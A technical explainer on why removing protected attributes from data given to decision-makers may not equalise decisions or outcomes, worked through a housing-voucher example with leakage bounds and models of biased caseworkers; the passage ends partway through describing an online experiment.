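# Why removing sensitive attributes from representations may not equalise outcomes when human decisions are biased

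## What is removed, who decides, and which outcome is meant?

Fair representation learning is a branch of machine learning that removes information about race, sex, age or another protected attribute from people's data before anyone uses the data to make decisions about them. Researchers designed it mainly for automated decisions, in which a program uses only the cleaned data. In housing, hiring, lending and medicine, a person often makes the final decision, and what happens to the applicant afterwards depends on still other people. Groups can therefore have unequal outcomes even when the decision-maker's data contain no information about the attribute.

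*Learning Representational Disparities* by Ravishankar, Shah and Neill (2025) uses the example of a housing agency that grants rent vouchers. The agency has a file on each family that applies. The file contains the family's ordinary features X (income, household size, rental history and current address) and a protected attribute S, which is 1 for families in the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. If the agency tries attribute removal, it gives its caseworker a representation Z instead of the full file. Z might be a vector of numbers from a neural network, a single score, or the paper file with some lines blacked out. The caseworker then makes the decision H, which is either to grant a voucher (H = 1) or to refuse one (H = 0). The outcome Y is whether the family has found a home some weeks later (Y = 1) or not (Y = 0).

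The file leads to the representation, the representation to the decision, and the decision to the outcome. Attribute removal changes only what goes into Z. It does not change how the representation affects the decision or how the decision affects the outcome, and equal treatment can break down at either link even if an agency completely fixes the other. The caseworker may learn or guess the family's race from another source and act on it. Or the caseworker may be scrupulously fair while landlords turn away families in group S = 1, so that the same voucher gives them a smaller chance of a home.

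### Measuring the two gaps

The decision gap is the rate of favourable decisions in group S = 1 minus the rate in group S = 0. The outcome gap is the same difference in the rate of good outcomes.

decision gap = P(H = 1 | S = 1) − P(H = 1 | S = 0)

outcome gap = P(Y = 1 | S = 1) − P(Y = 1 | S = 0)

A negative value means that the disadvantaged group does worse. Much of the technical literature drops the sign. For instance, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, use the absolute difference between two groups in a model's rate of positive predictions; when it is zero, the model satisfies "demographic parity". The sign matters because an agency might deliberately give group S = 1 more vouchers, and an absolute value cannot distinguish that policy from its opposite. Neither gap proves that anyone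 discriminated, because both compare raw rates, and the families in the two groups may differ in income or in anything else that X contains.

What lies between a decision and its result is the outcome model, P(Y | H, S, X): the probability that a family of a given group, with given features, finds a home after a given decision. The decision effect is how much a voucher raises that probability, compared with a refusal:

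decision effect = P(Y = 1 | H = 1, S, X) − P(Y = 1 | H = 0, S, X)

The subtraction gives the true effect only if nothing outside S and X influenced both the caseworker's decision and whether the family found a home. In the outcome model, families in group S = 1 may find homes less often with or without a voucher, or the voucher may help them less. The outcome gap depends on this model as well as on the agency's decisions.

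### Where fair representations came from

Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2013) introduced the method in *Learning Fair Representations*. They worried that a system trained on historical decisions would inherit their bias, and that hiding one attribute from it would not help much when many others correlate with that attribute. They proposed a new encoding of each person with two competing aims: to keep as much information as possible, and to remove whatever reveals membership of the protected group.

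The encoding was also meant to split the work between two parties, an idea Zemel and colleagues took from Cynthia Dwork and others. An impartial party, perhaps a regulator, builds the encoding. A vendor then builds any classifier it likes, using only the encoding. The regulator does not have to inspect each vendor's model, and one encoding can serve many tasks. In *10 Years of Fair Representations*, Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024) regard this "separation of concerns" as the one advantage that other fairness methods lack. They also judge that the field's basic concepts and aims have not changed since 2013.

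Madras, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations*, describe two kinds of vendor that the data owner should prepare for. An indifferent vendor wants accurate predictions and does not care whether they are fair, while an adversarial vendor wants to discriminate by S. Even the adversarial vendor has only Z to work with, so the scheme does not account for a caseworker who learns more by interviewing the family. It also does not account for landlords, whose bias can affect the outcome after the caseworker's decision. Ravishankar and colleagues make this second criticism directly, arguing that earlier fair-representation methods do not extend easily to cases where an outcome follows the human decision and the outcome model is itself biased.

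### Four ways to remove an attribute

The simplest way to remove a sensitive attribute S is to delete its column and pass on the other features, X. This is called fairness through unawareness, and the law sometimes requires it. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars credit-scoring models from using protected attributes as inputs, according to *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a chapter from Stanford's MSE 125 course. But deleting S leaves its proxies, which are other features that correlate with it. In a segregated city, one can guess a family's race from its postcode, and a first name usually reveals an applicant's sex. The same problem arose in American law long before it did in machine learning. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (Feldman, Friedler and colleagues, 2014) cites *Griggs v. Duke Power*, in which the Supreme Court ruled against an employer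 whose hiring criteria, intelligence tests and high-school diplomas, did not include race but correlated with it.

A more ambitious approach is to learn a representation that is statistically independent of S. Independence means that Z has the same distribution in both groups:

P(Z = z | S = 1) = P(Z = z | S = 0) for every value z

Someone who sees only Z then learns nothing about which group a family belongs to beyond what they could infer from the overall group sizes. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, call this marginal representation invariance. If a decision-maker uses only such a Z, the decisions are also independent of S.

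Zemel and colleagues pursued independence with a set of prototypes, which one can picture as a few dozen imaginary applicants. The method assigns each real applicant to the prototypes with certain probabilities, higher for the prototypes that lie closer. Training then moves the prototypes around to minimise a weighted sum of three penalties:

L = A_z · L_z + A_x · L_x + A_y · L_y

L_z is the sum, over all prototypes, of the difference between the two groups' average probability of assignment. L_x is the error in reconstructing the original features from the prototypes, and L_y is the error in predicting the label. Whoever sets the weights A decides how much accuracy to give up for independence. Other methods also aim for independence. Feldman and colleagues alter the features until nobody can predict S from them. "Concept erasure" methods find the directions in a model's internal representation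 along which the groups differ, and project them out. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example.

*Censoring Representations with an Adversary* (Edwards and Storkey, 2015) also uses training to remove S, but with two neural networks that have opposing objectives. The encoder turns the file into Z, and the adversary tries to predict S from Z. In alternating steps, the adversary adjusts its parameters to predict S better, and the encoder adjusts its own to make S harder to predict. With only this objective, the encoder could succeed by mapping every family to the same constant, so Edwards and Storkey also penalise it when Z becomes useless for reconstructing the file or for predicting the label.

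The aim is still independence, but the test is only whether one particular adversary fails to recover the sensitive attribute, which is a weaker condition. Mogharabin and colleagues criticise earlier erasure methods for this reason, and *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) warns that a later user with a more powerful model may recover what the adversary could not. The technique is still in use. *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applies it to foundation models for tables and still includes the 2013 prototype method among its baselines.

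Redaction is the form of removal that a human reader is most likely to meet. Someone blacks out the name, the photograph and any remark in the notes that discloses the family's group. Names matter because readers draw conclusions from them. *Inaccurate Statistical Discrimination* (Bohren, Haggag and colleagues, 2020) describes a well-known experiment in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers identical résumés under names that suggested different groups. Redaction can also be automatic. Edwards and Storkey trained a network to remove surnames from pictures of faces, which left the faces visible. Like deleting a column, redaction removes an explicit statement of S but leaves the proxies in place.

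### What the caseworker adds

Side information, W, is everything a decision-maker sees or believes beyond the representation, Z. For the caseworker, it includes the family's appearance at interview, an accent on the telephone, and what she already thinks about people of that group. Her decision depends on both Z and W, and changing Z removes nothing from W.

Economists usually sort the resulting discrimination into two types, which Onuchic (2022), in *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination*, surveys. Statistical discrimination runs through beliefs. In a model that Edmund Phelps published in 1972, an employer cannot observe a worker's productivity, only a noisy signal of it, and so leans partly on the average for the worker's group. With normally distributed productivity and noise, the best estimate is

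estimate = λ × signal + (1 − λ) × group average

where λ, between 0 and 1, is the share of the signal's variation within the group that reflects real differences in productivity. Two workers with the same signal get different estimates if the employer thinks their groups have different averages. The noisier the signal, the more the group counts.

Now suppose that the caseworker doesn't want to waste vouchers, so she tries to judge which families will manage to use one. She believes that families in group S = 1 succeed less often, and scores them lower. She may be right, because landlords refuse them. In that case, unfairness at the link from decision to outcome also affects the decision, even though the caseworker bears the group no ill will.

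The decision-maker's beliefs may also be wrong. Classic models of statistical discrimination assume correct beliefs, but Bohren and colleagues argue that this is often unrealistic because people hold stereotypes or lack the relevant figures. Such errors can last where feedback is poor. For example, a caseworker who refuses a family a voucher never finds out how the family would have fared with one.

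Taste-based discrimination comes from preferences. In Gary Becker's 1957 model, employers dislike employing Black workers who are exactly as productive as white ones. The corresponding caseworker thinks two families equally likely to succeed but demands a stronger case from one of them. Her distaste for the group raises the threshold that her estimate of the family's chances must meet, whereas a belief about the group would change the estimate itself. Kenneth Arrow objected that competition should drive out prejudiced employers, since unprejudiced ones would make more money. Even if that holds in a labour market, it does not apply to a public housing agency, which has no competitors.

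A record of refusals alone cannot show whether they came from beliefs about a group or dislike of it. Bohren and colleagues prove that many combinations of belief and preference produce the same pattern of decisions. To tell these apart, they suggest giving decision-makers accurate figures about the groups, which should change the decisions of people with mistaken beliefs but probably not those of people who dislike a group.

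Some unequal treatment fits neither type. Onuchic separates out institutional discrimination, a term that the sociologists Mario Small and Devah Pager use for differences that arise from organisational rules or from people following the law. A landlord's requirement that every applicant have a long credit history could be an example. It would lower the chances of families in group S = 1 after they receive the voucher, even if nobody involved were prejudiced against them or held any belief about them.

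### Labels are often old decisions

A model learns from a dataset in which one column, the label, holds the answer to predict. Papers on fairness commonly write Y for the label, whether it records a decision or the outcome that follows, a difference that matters a great deal in the voucher case. Zemel and colleagues define Y as the "classification decision for an individual" and soon afterwards call its values in the training set outcomes. Feldman and colleagues give "will hire" as an example of the class to predict, and they treat the selection itself as the outcome of a selection process. Treating the decision as the outcome does little harm if the analysis stops at the decision, but in the voucher case it leaves out the whole link from H to Y.

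Many labels are past human decisions. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) discusses graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women were rejected more often than men because they more often applied to departments with low admission rates. The admissions variable records the university's decisions, not how applicants would have done in their studies. Other labels look like outcomes but partly depend on decisions. For example, courts use scores that predict re-arrest, which according to the Stanford chapter reflects patterns of policing as well as offending.

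The housing agency's archive might have a column for "voucher granted". A model trained to predict that column would learn to predict earlier caseworkers' decisions, H. Whether the families found homes is the outcome, Y, which the agency may or may not have recorded in a separate column. Even a complete record of Y would show each family's outcome only under the decision it received.

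## When does removing the attribute make decisions independent of it?

If the housing agency's representation Z has the same distribution in both groups and the caseworker looks at nothing else, both groups will receive vouchers at the same rate, whatever rule she follows and even if she wants to discriminate. This still holds if she decides borderline files by coin toss, as long as the coin toss is independent of Z and S jointly.

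The proof is short. The rate of grants in group s is an average over the values of Z:

P(H = 1 | S = s) = Σ_z P(H = 1 | Z = z, S = s) · P(Z = z | S = s)

The caseworker uses only Z and unrelated noise, so the first factor is P(H = 1 | Z = z) in both groups. Z is independent of S, so the second factor is P(Z = z). Since neither factor depends on s, the decision gap is zero. Parikh and colleagues give the same argument for a model's predictions.

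Information theory has a more general version, the data-processing inequality:

I(H; S) ≤ I(Z; S)

Here I is mutual information, which measures how much you can learn about one variable from another. It is zero exactly when the two are independent. Processing Z can lose information about S but cannot add any.

### When independence is only approximate

Real representations rarely match the two groups perfectly. The total variation distance measures how far apart they are:

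TV = ½ Σ_z | P(Z = z | S = 1) − P(Z = z | S = 0) |

It runs from 0, when the distributions coincide, to 1, when the groups have no value of Z in common. The decision gap cannot exceed it in either direction. To see why, subtract one group's grant rate from the other's:

decision gap = Σ_z P(H = 1 | Z = z) · [P(Z = z | S = 1) − P(Z = z | S = 0)]

The brackets sum to zero, so the positive ones add up to TV and the negative ones to −TV. A caseworker disadvantages group S = 1 most by refusing every file with a positive bracket and granting every file with a negative one, which makes the gap −TV. *FairBED* (2026), a paper on choosing which data to collect, uses the same bound for the features a model receives.

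Suppose Z is a score with three values. In group S = 0, 30% of families score low, 40% medium and 30% high; in group S = 1, 35% score low, 40% medium and 25% high. The distance between the two distributions is 0.05, so the gap in grant rates is at most 5 percentage points. A caseworker who grants only the high scores reaches that limit, granting 30% of families in S = 0 and 25% in S = 1. If she grants 80% of the high scores, half of the medium ones and 20% of the low ones, the rates are 50% and 47%.

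The distance also limits how well anyone can guess S from Z. With groups of equal size, the best possible accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, or 52.5% in this example. If a classifier guesses S with accuracy a, the distance must be at least 2a − 1, so trying to guess S is a useful test of whether removal has worked.

### Dropping the column

Deleting S from the data usually fails that test, because other columns act as proxies for it. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (Besse, del Barrio and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect on the Adult income data, which describe about 48,000 people from a 1994 US census. The task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and researchers often use it as a stand-in for credit scoring. The share of women who earn more than that is 0.36 times the share of men. Besse and colleagues trained three kinds of model with and without the gender column. Removing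 the column barely changed accuracy or the ratio between women's and men's rates of positive predictions. They then changed the gender on individual records and checked whether the predictions changed, a test that French courts accept as evidence of discrimination. The test detected nothing, because the other columns already carried the information about gender.

Women in this sample did earn less, so an accurate model would show some gap with or without the column. The experiment establishes that the column itself had almost no effect on the gap.

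Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, repeated the exercise on four problems from public policy and social services, in which a model picks the people, buildings or projects that most need attention. They compared recall, the share of true cases that the model picks, between groups. Recall differs from the decision gap, but the same proxies affect both.

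| Problem | Attribute dropped | Effect on the disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health outreach, Kansas | Race | Somewhat worse |
| Housing inspections, San Jose | Median income | None |
| School dropout, El Salvador | Age relative to grade | Somewhat better, with less precise selection |
| Classroom crowdfunding, US | Poverty level | Somewhat better |

The disparity never disappeared. Removing the attribute can even increase it, because a model with access to the attribute may learn patterns specific to the disadvantaged group and so make fewer mistakes about its members.

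### Traces in learned representations

Learned representations are supposed to remove the proxies too, but a new classifier can sometimes recover the attribute even when the adversary used in training could not. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets while an adversary tried to recover the writer's race, using dialect as a stand-in. After 50 rounds of training, the adversary was right 49.0% of the time, no better than chance. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier of the same design on the same tweets, and it was right 56.0% of the time. When they instead trained the network to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, the new classifier was right about race 63.1% of the time.

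Without adversarial training the figures were 64.5% and 71.5%, so the method removed a good part of the information. But the groups were of equal size, so by the formula above a hostile decision-maker could still open a gap of 12 points with an accuracy of 56.0%, or 26 points with 63.1%. The adversary's own score had implied a gap of about 2 points.

*Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same failure with a plain logistic regression as the new classifier. It explains the failure by the limited capacity of adversaries and by the correlation between sensitive attributes and the prediction target.

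Concept erasure has a similar weakness. LEACE, a widely used method, makes the average of Z equal in both groups, so no linear classifier can beat chance on the data used to fit LEACE. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied it to photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. The paper measured how well classifiers could recover the erased attribute using AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, where 0.5 is chance. A linear classifier scored exactly 0.5 on the fitting data and between 0.538 and 0.554 on new faces. A small neural network scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

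An earlier method, from Bower, Niss and colleagues' *Debiasing representations by removing unwanted variation due to protected attributes* (2018), also guarantees only zero correlation with the attribute among people who are alike in legitimate respects, which is weaker than independence. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026), Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti built a method that targets nonlinear traces of the attribute and tracked how much useful information it destroys as it removes them. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) still says that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees of complete erasure.

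Cerrato and colleagues suspect a more basic obstacle to removing S from Z. If every layer of a network maps different inputs to different outputs, one could in principle run the network backwards, so Z contains exactly as much information about S as the original file did. Their theorem does not apply to networks that add random noise, round their values coarsely or use activation functions that merge different inputs. It also does not show that anyone can extract the information in practice.

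Traces of the attribute left in a representation do harm only when a decision-maker uses them, and an ordinary decision-maker may not. Parikh and colleagues tested a range of methods, and none reached exact independence, but the gaps in their models' predictions became small. They trained one classifier to predict income on a version of the Adult data in which they had widened the difference between the groups. The gap in its predictions was 40 points before alignment and 4 afterwards, although other classifiers could still recover the attribute with an AUROC of 0.58.

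### What a leakage bound guarantees

The agency might prefer a guarantee that also covers hostile users. *Learning Smooth and Fair Representations* (2020) defines a "demographic parity certificate" as an upper limit on the gap of every classifier that uses Z. It also notes that a purely random Z gets a perfect certificate but is useless. *FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2022) restricted the values that the representation can take to produce the first certificates meant for practical use.

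Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, lets the user choose the limit ε and the acceptable risk of failure δ. It holds out part of the data, builds a candidate representation from the rest, and trains a separate adversary to make the gap as wide as possible. It then uses the held-out data to compute an upper confidence bound on that gap, and returns no representation if the bound exceeds ε. This guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no model using Z will have a gap above ε, whatever it predicts. In experiments with δ = 0.1, FRG stayed within the limit at least 90% of the time, while most older methods did not do so consistently.

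The proof assumes independent draws from one fixed population, a sample large enough for the statistical test, and the best possible adversary. In practice, Luo and colleagues train an approximation to that adversary, so a stronger one might find a wider gap. The guarantee no longer holds if the mix of applicants changes.

Other work limits mutual information instead of the gap. Zamani, Changizi and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint*, ask how much a representation can reveal about a task when I(Z; S) is at most ε. They derive upper and lower bounds on this amount, assuming the joint distribution of the data is known, though a real agency would have to estimate it. They also show why one might tolerate some leakage. Suppose the file records only which of two districts a family lives in, and the groups differ in how often they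 live in each. If Z is computed from that file alone, it can be independent of S only by ignoring the district, which leaves it with no information about the family.

A small ε can still permit a noticeable gap. For two groups of equal size, Pinsker's inequality gives TV ≤ √(2ε), with information measured in nats (natural-log units). An ε of 0.01 therefore allows a gap of up to 14 percentage points. A two-valued Z nearly reaches that limit if one value occurs in 57% of one group and 43% of the other.

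Several neighbouring guarantees cover something else:

- Zamani, Özgür and Skoglund (2025), in *An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness with Equalized Odds Constraint*, require Z to be independent of S among people with the same true value of the task. Across the whole population they allow a small dependence. Their solution is an approximation for small leakage, and it assumes that the features relate to S only through the task.
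- *FairSplit* (2026) bounds the distance between the groups' average logits, the raw scores a model computes before it picks a class. Two groups can have the same average score and still differ in how many people clear the cut-off.
- *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) limits what a trained model reveals about the sensitive attributes in its training sample. The paper treats the step from that sample to the population as a separate problem.

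### Two harmless facts that reveal the group together

A caseworker who interviews the family has side information W as well as Z. The total variation bound still applies to her decisions, but it now uses the distance between the groups' joint distributions of Z and W. If she can see which group the family belongs to, that distance is 1 and the bound no longer limits how much her decision rates can differ between groups. People also guess at information that a file leaves out.

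Nor is it enough to check that W is independent of S. Let S and U be two separate tosses of a fair coin. Set Z = U, and set W = U xor S, which is 1 when the two coins differ and 0 when they match. Four cases are equally likely:

| S | U | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Z and W are each 1 half the time in both groups, so neither alone helps predict S. But they agree in every row with S = 0 and disagree in every row with S = 1. A caseworker who grants vouchers when Z and W agree therefore gives one to everyone with S = 0 and to no one with S = 1, although the total variation distance for Z is zero. W is independent of Z and of S separately, which is why the original guarantee required the coin toss to be independent of the two jointly.

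In a less artificial case, the agency replaces each family's income with its rank within the family's own group, so both groups have the same distribution of ranks. Suppose the median income is $40,000 in group S = 0 and $30,000 in group S = 1. If a family's file shows the middle rank and its payslip at interview shows $30,000, the caseworker knows the family is in group S = 1.

He and colleagues, who also use the coin example, prove that something like this must happen whenever the groups differ in how often the label is positive. In that case, if Z is independent of S but still helps to predict the label, it must reveal something about S to anyone who knows the label. Otherwise, the group with more positive labels would more often receive the values of Z associated with positive labels, and Z alone would reveal information about S. On the Adult data, Parikh and colleagues recovered the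 attribute with an AUROC of 0.58 from Z alone, but 0.85 among people with the same label.

Removing an attribute can make it easier to detect for someone who knows the label. He et al. studied chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital, where the diagnosis was a collapsed lung and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube. One existing method subtracts the average difference between patients with and without a tube. After this subtraction, a neural network given the diagnosis detected the tube better than it did in the untouched data, with an AUROC 0.066 to 0.142 higher. A chest tube is not a protected attribute, but the same arithmetic would apply to one. A caseworker seldom knows the label in advance, though she may learn something close to it from a good interview.

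### Equal rates, wrong families

Even if Z is independent of S and the caseworker sees only Z, the theorem concerns only the two groups' rates. Which families get the vouchers depends on what Z retains, and training retains whatever predicts the label, which in the agency's archive is an earlier caseworker's decision.

Take four families in group S = 1. Earlier caseworkers distrusted applicants of that group from one district, where A and B live.

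| Family | Chance of finding a home with a voucher | Score learned from past decisions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Four families in group S = 0 have the same four chances, and their scores match those chances. The agency turns each score into a rank within the family's own group, which makes Z independent of S, and gives vouchers to the top two families in each group. Half of each group gets a voucher, so the decision gap is zero. But the expected number of homes is only 0.9 for C and D, the two families chosen in group S = 1, compared with 1.5 for the two chosen in group S = 0.

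Nothing in the training objective corrects this order. In the method of Zemel and colleagues, the independence penalty compares group averages, which stay the same if A and C swap places. The penalty for mispredicting labels is then lowest for the order that best reproduces the old decisions. Setting a separate cut-off for each group does not correct the order either. Lamba and colleagues note that such adjustments shift or stretch the scores within a group without reordering them. When Besse and colleagues lowered the cut-off for women on the Adult data, the model selected a larger share of women and also wrongly predicted that more women earned over $50,000.

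How much this matters depends on the form of the old bias. If earlier caseworkers marked down every family in group S = 1 by the same amount, the order within the group stays the same. Equal rates then undo the bias exactly, provided that the two groups really have the same chances. The employer in Phelps's model also preserves the order, because a better signal always raises the estimate. But bias that falls unevenly within the group, such as distrust of one district, can change the order.

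The agency cannot tell from accuracy figures which kind of bias it has inherited. Parikh and colleagues cite a lower limit on the errors of any rule that gives both groups positive decisions at the same rate. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their rates of positive labels. If past caseworkers granted vouchers to 50% of one group and 30% of the other, the error rates of such a rule add up to at least 20 percentage points. When the labels are biased, some of those errors correct past decisions and others are new mistakes, and the agency cannot tell them apart from its records of past decisions.

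## What does a biased person do with a prediction that ignores the attribute?

A caseworker who interviews families can usually see which group they belong to, so a guarantee for someone who sees only Z does not cover her. Giving her a prediction that ignores the attribute may not move her towards equal treatment. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2023) presents a model of a person who exaggerates the difference between two groups. She keeps the whole exaggeration after seeing a prediction that ignores the group, but gives up most of it after seeing one that uses the group.

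The bias in this model is a mistaken belief. The caseworker dislikes neither group and wants her estimates to be as accurate as possible.

### Updating on an average

Suppose the agency scores each family's search for a home from 0 to 100, and the caseworker has to estimate the score in advance. For simplicity, all the families have the same income, household size and other features X, and differ only in S. Scores in each group vary around the group's true mean with variance σ².

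The caseworker does not know the two group means, but before she sees any data she has a best guess for each. Her uncertainty about each mean has variance τ², so a small τ² means she is sure of her guesses. She treats the two means as independent, so learning about one group would not change her guess about the other.

She then receives a prediction computed from n past families, half of them from each group. The blind prediction is the average score of all n families, while the aware prediction is the average score of the n/2 families in the applicant's own group. She combines the prediction with her prior belief using Bayes' rule, without ever seeing the past families.

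Suppose she believes that group S = 0 averages 70 and group S = 1 averages 60, while the true means are 61 and 59. The believed difference δ is then 10, and the true difference Δ is 2. Let σ² be 100, τ² be 25 and n be 40. The disparity is her estimate for a family in S = 0 minus her estimate for a family in S = 1, so a positive disparity means she rates the disadvantaged group lower.

With the aware prediction, each estimate is a weighted average of her prior guess and the group's past scores. The prior gets a weight of σ² / (σ² + (n/2)τ²), which is 100/600 or one sixth, and the data get the other five sixths. The expected disparity mixes the believed and true differences in the same proportions:

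expected disparity = (σ²δ + (n/2)τ²Δ) / (σ² + (n/2)τ²) = (100 × 10 + 500 × 2) / 600 ≈ 3.3

We can split her beliefs about the two group means into their average and the difference between them. The blind prediction measures only the average. A prediction of 60 is just as likely if both groups average 60 as if one averages 65 and the other 55. She can't infer the difference from the average either, because under her prior the covariance between the sum of the two means and their difference is τ² − τ² = 0.

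If the blind prediction is 60, she therefore lowers her overall average from 65 to 60.8 and keeps the groups 5 points either side of it, at 65.8 and 55.8. The disparity is still 10 points, and her estimate for the disadvantaged group is now less accurate. It was 1 point above the truth and is now 3.2 points below it, because her main mistake was overrating the other group, but she lowered her estimates for both groups in response to the blind prediction.

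The table compares these results with those the agency would get by using the prediction directly, without a caseworker. The error is the expected squared error of the estimate, excluding variation between individual families that nobody in this example could predict.

| Who estimates | Prediction | Expected disparity | Expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworker | None | 10 | 41.0 |
| Caseworker | Blind | 10 | 18.4 |
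| Caseworker | Aware | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| Automated | Blind | 0 | 3.5 |
| Automated | Aware | 2 | 5.0 |

An automated system removes the disparity by ignoring the group. With only 40 past families, this also makes it slightly more accurate, because the blind average draws on twice as many cases. With more than 100 families, the aware prediction is more accurate, so the agency has to choose between accuracy and equality. The caseworker doesn't have to make that choice, because the aware prediction makes her both more accurate and more even-handed.

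A voucher is a yes-or-no decision, so a narrower disparity in estimates changes it only if the cut-off lies between the caseworker's estimates under the two predictions. Suppose she grants vouchers to families she expects to score at least 58. With the blind prediction, she estimates 55.8 for everyone in S = 1 and refuses them, while with the aware prediction she estimates 59.2 and accepts them. If the cut-off is 60, she refuses them either way. Gillis and colleagues modelled estimates rather than binary decisions, but they expect their main conclusions to carry over to cut-off rules.

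### The reversal theorem

The general result does not need normal distributions for the caseworker's beliefs or equal numbers of past cases. It assumes what Gillis and colleagues call δ-disparate beliefs: even after learning the true overall average, she would still expect a difference of at least δ. If the true difference is at least zero but smaller than δ, and some technical conditions hold, then with enough past cases from both groups

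disparity with the aware prediction < δ ≤ disparity with the blind prediction

with a probability as close to 1 as one likes. The disparity with no prediction at all is also at least δ. A companion theorem covers accuracy. When the true difference is above zero, a large enough training set makes the aware prediction better for the caseworker on both counts, whereas in automated use it increases the disparity as the price of accuracy.

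How many past families are enough depends on how noisy the scores are and how stubborn the caseworker is. In the example, 4 past families would reduce the disparity only to 7.3, and 400 would reduce it to 2.2. In expectation, the disparity never falls below the true difference of 2, because an accurate prediction gives her no reason to go lower.

The assumption about the overall average matters because people are often surer about one group than another. Suppose the caseworker knows group S = 0 well, with a prior variance of 5, and group S = 1 poorly, with a variance of 45. A blind prediction of 60 is again below the 65 she expected, but now she attributes most of the shortfall to the group she knows less about. Her estimates become 69.2 and 52.5, and the disparity rises from 10 to 16.7. A prediction above 65 would have narrowed it. So a blind prediction can change the difference she believes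 exists, but the direction depends on whether the prediction is above or below what she expected, not on how the groups actually differ.

The model also assumes that she considers one prediction at a time. A caseworker who recorded predictions and later results for both groups could work out the real difference between them, though housing agencies rarely give their staff this feedback.

### Where the result stops

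The theorem applies to people who exaggerate the difference between the groups. If the caseworker instead believes that both groups average 60, when the true means are 61 and 59, the blind prediction leaves her disparity at 0 and the aware one raises it to 1.7. With 40 past families, the aware prediction also makes her estimates slightly less accurate than the blind one does. With more than 84 families, it makes them more accurate but still less equal, so there is the same trade-off between accuracy and equality as in an automated system. An agency that doesn't know what its staff believe can't use the theorem to decide which prediction to give them.

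The records must also be accurate. If past caseworkers' bias distorted the scores, so that group S = 1 appears to do 15 points worse instead of 2, the aware prediction raises the disparity to 14.2, while the blind prediction would have left it at 10. Gillis and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the attribute may correct for biased data, but their model assumes the data are unbiased. That assumption seriously limits the model when the labels are earlier human decisions. Proxies such as postcode raise the same problem, because removing them can hide a true difference from the caseworker, and keeping them can pass on past bias.

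The more certain a person is, the less data changes her beliefs. With a prior variance of 1 instead of 25, the aware prediction reduces the disparity only from 10 to 8.7. If the caseworker rules out any difference smaller than 8, no amount of evidence will bring her estimate below 8. Gillis and colleagues call such a prior dogmatic, and the theorem doesn't cover it because the theorem applies only when the person considers the true value possible.

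Evidence does not change a dislike of a group either. Suppose the caseworker takes 4 points off every family in S = 1 because she dislikes the group. If her beliefs about the groups are already right, the disparity is 6 points with either prediction. If she also believes in the 10-point difference, the disparity is 14 points with the blind prediction and 7.3 with the aware one. The aware prediction brings her beliefs closer to the truth, but she still takes off the 4 points.

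*Can Unbiased Predictive AI Amplify Bias?* (Khan, 2023), a preliminary draft, studies a bias that stays fixed in this way, whether it comes from distaste or from a false belief that nobody corrects. In Khan's model, a loan officer receives an unbiased but noisy prediction of each applicant's risk of default, adds a constant penalty for minority applicants, and refuses anyone whose total exceeds a cut-off. Khan finds that when the prediction becomes more precise, some minority applicants face more discrimination.

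With a cut-off of 50%, the lender should approve an applicant whose true risk is 45%. An officer who applies a 10-point penalty to minority applicants would approve this applicant if they were white and the prediction were exact. If the prediction's errors have a standard deviation of 10 points, the officer refuses the applicant 69% of the time if they belong to the minority and 31% of the time otherwise. Halving that standard deviation changes the figures to 84% and 16%. The minority applicant is refused more often because the smaller errors are less likely to produce a prediction low enough to offset the penalty, which Khan describes as being less likely to be "saved by randomness".

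But for an applicant with a true risk of 35%, the same improvement cuts the difference in refusal rates from 24 points to 16. Total discrimination can therefore rise or fall, depending on how many applicants are just under the cut-off. An agency that saw it rise after buying a better model might blame the model, even though the officer's penalty had not changed.

All of these cases assume that the person can see the group. If she cannot, the disparity with a blind prediction is 0 whatever she believes, and an aware prediction would do harm by introducing a difference of up to 2 points. Hiding the group imperfectly removes only part of the disparity. A caseworker who guesses the group correctly three times in four, and treats each guess as fact, still has an average disparity of 5 with the blind prediction.

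### The mathematics-test experiment

Gillis and colleagues tested their idea with 1,241 people from the recruitment platform Prolific, who made 14,248 guesses. Participants saw profiles of people who had taken a six-question mathematics test in an earlier study, and guessed how well each had done. They earned more for accurate guesses. Every profile showed the test-taker's gender and age, and whether they had a four-year college degree, so participants didn't have to infer the group.

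Each participant also received an "assistant", which was an average score from other test-takers. The average covered everyone, people in the same age range as the person in the profile, or people with the same age range and level of education. Each of these three versions either pooled men and women or included only people of the same gender as the person in the profile. The researchers assigned participants to the resulting six conditions at random.

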